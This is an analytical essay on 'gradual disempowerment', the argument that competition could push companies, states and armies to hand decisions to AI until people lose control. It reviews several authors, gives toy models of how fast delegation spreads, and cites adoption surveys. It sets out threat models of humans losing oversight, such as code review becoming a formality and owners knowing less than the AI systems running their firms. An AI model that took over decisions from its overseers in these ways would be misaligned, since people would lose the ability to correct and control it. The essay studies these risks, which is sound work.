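Even if developers removed every selfish trait from their models, people could lose their say in how companies and governments run. Suppose every bank licenses the same obedient model, which never changes. Some banks let it approve loans, while others only ask it for advice. If the banks that hand over the decision grow faster, or other banks copy them, fewer people will decide who gets a loan.

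The unit of selection in this example is the practice of delegation, a routine in Nelson and Winter's sense. Banks differ in how much they delegate, each bank tends to keep its practice from year to year, imitators copy it, and it affects how well a bank does. No AI system evolves in the example, and this version of the displacement argument works whether AI systems are domesticated or feral. The argument depends on how much organizations gain by delegating and how quickly others follow them.

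### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this argument at length in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, since companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

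In the United States, pay for labour amounts to about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. The two are connected, because most people have money to spend only if they can sell their work. Competition could break the connection as follows:

1. AI systems come to make better and faster decisions than managers about investments, supplies and budgets.
2. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind companies that give the systems more authority.
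3. Investors favour companies that rely on AI, because a company can copy a system much faster than it can train a person.
4. Workers and employers who expect AI to take over a job stop paying for training in it, which makes people less able to compete.
5. Wages shrink as a share of income, so companies have less reason to produce what most people want.

The argument about states starts from Tilly's account of how rulers came to depend on their subjects. A government that needs educated workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers has reason to provide schools and political rights. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and machines did most of the policing, the government would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Soldiers and officials can also refuse an order, which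 limits what a ruler can do. Governments might give up these restraints because AI administration is cheaper or because a rival state has adopted it.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition between communities put a rough limit on how harmful a custom could become. Communities needed their members to work and fight, so those whose customs ruined their own members tended to lose out to others. If machines did the work and the fighting, a community could neglect its people and still win. Selection between communities would continue, but it would no longer favour those that look after people. This argument depends on AI being able to replace nearly all human work, so it applies little to organizations that still need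 staff.

Kulveit and colleagues say that decision-makers who resist the pressure to use fewer people will eventually be replaced by those who don't. They do not estimate how large an advantage using fewer people would give or how long the replacement would take.

### Which people would lose power?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a company can hand every decision to AI while its human owners keep the profits. An owner who never checks on the AI can compete as hard as anyone, if the AI really works for the owner. Power would then probably become concentrated among investors, executives and officials, rather than all humans losing it. The essay also asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves, when truthful AI advisers could warn them.

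This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it leaves much of the displacement argument intact, because most people would still lose their roles and influence. The objection also depends on AI systems reliably serving their owners. If they serve them imperfectly, an owner who stops checking may not find out what the company is doing.

The same essay describes how even owners might lose control. People who worry about AI would start fewer AI companies and delegate less to AI, so their share of the economy would shrink. Others would make money by delegating more, and come to believe that this is right. Competition would then make willingness to delegate more common among the wealthiest people. The essay treats such outcomes as possible, but about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

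Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that enough AI systems would collude against people, because American and Chinese systems are unlikely to cooperate much. But competition could push humans out of decisions without collusion, since each bank can delegate to AI for its own reasons. The post also points out that cheap copies of models could spread ownership widely. This would help prevent a concentration of power, but millions of small owners could still let AI make their decisions.

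### How fast could delegation spread?

Suppose 10 per cent of the firms in an industry delegate a certain kind of decision to AI. Each year 95 per cent of these firms survive, compared with 93 per cent of the others. New firms replace the ones that close, and they delegate in the same proportion as the survivors. After one year the share that delegate has risen to only 10.2 per cent.

At 10 per cent there is one delegating firm for every nine others, and at 90 per cent there are nine for every one, so this ratio has to grow 81-fold. If it grows at a continuous rate r, that takes ln(81)/r years, or about 4.4/r. In this case r is ln(0.95/0.93), or about 0.021. Growth or imitation can make r much larger:

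| How the practice spreads | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of delegating firms survive each year, against 93% of others | 0.021 | 207 |
| Delegating firms grow 10% a year faster (share of the industry's sales) | 0.095 | 46 |
| Firms imitate slowly | 0.1 | 44 |
| Firms imitate quickly | 0.5 | 9 |

The last two rows are based on logistic growth, in which firms switch most often when many have already delegated and many others can still copy them. Closures alone would match the fastest rate only if about 42 per cent of the firms that did not delegate closed every year. So if delegation spreads through an economy within a decade, it will be mainly because managers chose it.

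Managers' beliefs then affect the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) compares reactions to AI with a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, managers who expect every rival to delegate decisions to AI may delegate first, and their rivals may take this as proof that they must follow. This can happen even if none of them has seen a company gain from delegating. Better evidence or a legal rule could therefore slow the spread of delegation.

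Managers can also take decisions back. If firms copy delegation at a rate of 0.5 a year and delegating firms abandon it at a rate of 0.1 a year, the share of firms that delegate levels off at 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 80 per cent.

### Do firms that use AI do better?

Official surveys show that use of AI is growing at about the fastest rate in the table. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share that said yes rose from about 3.7 per cent in October 2023 to 6 per cent a year later and 10 per cent in October 2025, which gives an r of about 0.5. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries with available data rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025, which also gives about 0.5.

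The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on the survey question. The Census Bureau now asks about AI in any business function, and in late April 2026, 19.8 per cent of firms said they used it. That figure is not comparable with the earlier 10 per cent because the question is now broader. In another American survey, asking the broader question raised the share from 7 per cent to 17 per cent.

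Evidence that firms gain from using AI is weaker than the growth in its use might suggest. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) reviews 44 recent studies of firms and AI and reports that the estimated effects on productivity are positive on average but still limited. One of the studies compared firms that develop their own AI with firms that buy it. The developers' productivity gains remained after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of firm that choose AI, but the buyers' gains did not, so the buyers may have been more productive for other reasons. This matters for the claim that competition forces everyone to adopt AI, because most firms will be buyers.

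Yu and colleagues had a language model read the passages about AI in large American companies' annual reports and score each company's adoption from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies had built AI deeply into their business, and a further 10 per cent used it in production. Profit margins followed a J-curve, falling at first as adoption rose and then rising among the companies with the most adoption. Revenue per employee was not significantly related to adoption.

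Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the higher margins. Technology companies made up two-thirds of those with the top two scores, and some of them profit from selling AI as well as from using it. Successful companies may also adopt AI sooner. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) found that among listed American companies, larger and more valuable ones were more likely to buy the business version of ChatGPT. A manager who copies the most valuable companies would therefore see many of them using AI, whether or not it had helped those companies.

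If the J-curve reflects cause and effect, competition could slow adoption at first. A company with thin margins might not survive the initial dip in productivity, while a rich one could wait for the gains. Later productivity gains translate only loosely into growth, so even a real advantage might take years to show in market shares.

### Using AI without handing over decisions

None of these figures measures how many decisions people have given up. *The Agentic Economy* says this of its own statistics and lists what better evidence would cover, such as which tasks a firm has delegated, who holds the right to decide, and whether people can override the system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision.

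Castellacci describes a case in which a company gained from AI without obviously giving up any decisions. In 2025 the consulting firm KPMG gave an AI assistant, sold by the software company SAP, access to 200,000 pages of its own records on moving clients between software systems. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. These gains came from people working with an assistant, so they are not evidence that KPMG would have done even better by letting the assistant run the projects.

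*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. As long as such teams do best, competition will favour companies that use a lot of AI but still leave decisions to people. It will favour delegating decisions to AI only where waiting for a person does more harm than that person's judgement does good. A few seconds may matter in high-speed trading, for example, while a week's delay may not matter when choosing where to build a factory.

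People who use AI systems could still come to delegate decisions to them gradually. Estep (2026) observes in *Instrumental succession* that AI companies already protect their systems, find resources for them and improve them. Earlier writers expected a powerful AI to do these things for itself in pursuit of some fixed goal. Estep argues that today's language models have no such goal, and that people do the work for them. In his account, people let the systems do more of this work as they improve, until the systems make most of the decisions about their own development. He compares this to a car that learns from its driver and takes over more of the driving until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

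Estep's main evidence comes from Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The engineers now mostly direct and review. Claude has rapidly taken over the writing of most code, but an engineer who can reject that code still makes the decision. Estep worries that review will become a formality once the code is too difficult for the reviewers to judge.

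Estep doubts that natural selection drives the process, because AI systems seem to lack large populations of variants, regular generations and other features of biological evolution. His account does not depend on selection, since a company with no competitors might still delegate to save its engineers' time. Reducing competition would therefore not be enough to keep people in charge. Estep suggests merging the major AI systems, and eventually people and AI, to avoid destructive rivalry. That would also remove the rival systems people could turn to if the merged one served them badly.

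### What could slow delegation or reverse it

Many of the usual obstacles to competitive selection apply here. Firms are slow to change their core routines, inefficient ones can survive for years, and states now hardly ever disappear. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some people expect unreliable AI systems and the difficulty of reorganizing to slow adoption, while others fear that new companies built around AI will speed up layoffs. Both could be right about different industries, since a new company has no old organization to change.

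Law also helps determine whether delegating work to AI saves money. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people must meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay payroll taxes, but incur few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. Suppose a reviewer earns $60,000 and the employer pays another $9,000 in payroll taxes, while software that does the job equally well costs $65,000. The employer saves $4,000 by choosing the software, but only because of the tax. Without it, the reviewer would be $5,000 cheaper, and competition would push firms to keep the person instead.

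Jedlička criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to organize against the use of AI and sometimes reverse it, as they have with other technologies. His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and respond. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion against such a response. But they say much more about how resistance could fail than about what might allow it to succeed.

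*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Depending on AI or temporarily handing over a decision is not enough. A bank that gave loan approvals to software last year can probably hire loan officers again.

Handing decisions back to people becomes harder if people stop learning the work. Suppose that loan officers' careers last forty years, their ages are spread evenly, and banks stop training new ones. After ten years, three-quarters of the original officers have not yet retired, though they may be out of practice. After thirty years, only a quarter remain, and nobody under fifty or so has ever done the job. A rule requiring banks to keep training some staff would preserve the option of going back, even if software made most of the decisions.

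### When imitation harms the imitators

A practice can spread through an industry even if every firm ends up worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lender in a market earns $10 million a year with human reviewers. One lender switches to software that answers applicants within minutes. It loses $2 million on additional bad loans but gains $5 million in profit from customers it takes from slower rivals, so it earns $13 million. The other managers see this and copy it. Once every lender has switched, none has a speed advantage, but each still loses the $2 million and earns only $8 million.

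Once every lender has switched, nobody gains customers by being fast, but they all still make the bad loans. Each now earns $8 million. A lender that went back to human reviewers on its own would avoid the bad loans but lose $5 million of business, and would earn only $5 million. No manager has made a foolish choice, but the lenders would all gain from a law that made everyone use human reviewers, and might even lobby for one.

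This trap exists only if the early gain comes at rivals' expense. If the software made lending cheaper without causing more bad loans, lenders and borrowers could both benefit. Castellacci suggests in his review that some purchases may have little to do with either kind of gain. He argues that when competitors can all buy the same customer-service tool, firms adopt it mainly to avoid falling behind.

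### Companies that can copy their staff

Firms have few offspring and pass on little to them, which has been the main obstacle to evolution among firms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that this would change if AI systems held every job. A company could then copy its best engineer, a whole successful team or its chief executive. In Patel's example, Google replaces all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of an AI version of its head, Sundar Pichai.

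Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers, much as Yudkowsky does, that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy. If staffing spin-offs with AI raised the share of a parent's unusual qualities that each one kept from 30 to 99 per cent, the share left after four generations would rise from less than 1 per cent to 96 per cent. Improvements could then accumulate over generations of companies, as they do in bacteria.

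Copying would not reproduce everything that makes a company succeed. A new branch staffed by perfect copies would still need customers, buildings, licences and a reputation. Patel himself expects data and intellectual property to become more valuable, because rivals could hire equally good AI staff but not get a company's private records. KPMG's assistant is a small example, since competitors can buy the same software but not the archive. A company could therefore pass on a great deal to its own offshoots that its rivals could not copy.

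Selection would also need differences between companies. If most of them rented AI staff from the same few developers, those staff might be nearly identical, and a fault in one model could appear in thousands of companies at once. Patel also considers a case in which one automated company grows until it takes over much of the economy. There would then be too few companies for selection among them to have much effect, although that company could still expand its most profitable departments and close the others. When Patel asked in an interview what the unit of selection would be among AI firms, Branwen suggested that it could move up from single models to large groups of minds, once people could copy such groups perfectly.

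Patel gives his picture a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right, and it assumes AI that can do almost any job. Under that assumption, it considerably strengthens the displacement argument, because new companies without human managers could multiply while existing ones kept theirs. It also casts doubt on whether owners would stay in control, because Patel expects the AI systems running a company to know almost everything about it and the shareholders to know no more than they do now.

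### Would armies have to follow?

The same argument looks stronger for military competition, because defeat can harm a country far more than losing a customer harms a bank. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that give AI more power. But an army may go decades without fighting an equal opponent, so it has fewer chances to learn what works than a company such as a bank, which gets its results every quarter. Generals who copy a rival's use of AI will often copy something that has never been tested in the kind of war they fear.

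An army can use AI without delegating decisions to it. Software that sorts satellite images leaves an officer to decide whether to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon may select its own target. An army could get most of the benefit of faster analysis and still require a person to approve each strike. The pressure to drop that requirement would be greatest where people are too slow, as in defence against incoming missiles, and much weaker in planning a campaign.

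*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that military operations could become too complex for people to oversee. It suggests that each country insist that its enemies keep humans in control of their weapons, because an autonomous system that pursues a military objective without compassion could be more dangerous than a hostile officer. If both sides accepted such a rule, neither would have to give up human control to keep pace with the other. Checking compliance would be harder than counting missiles, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer examined a target or simply approved whatever appeared on the screen.
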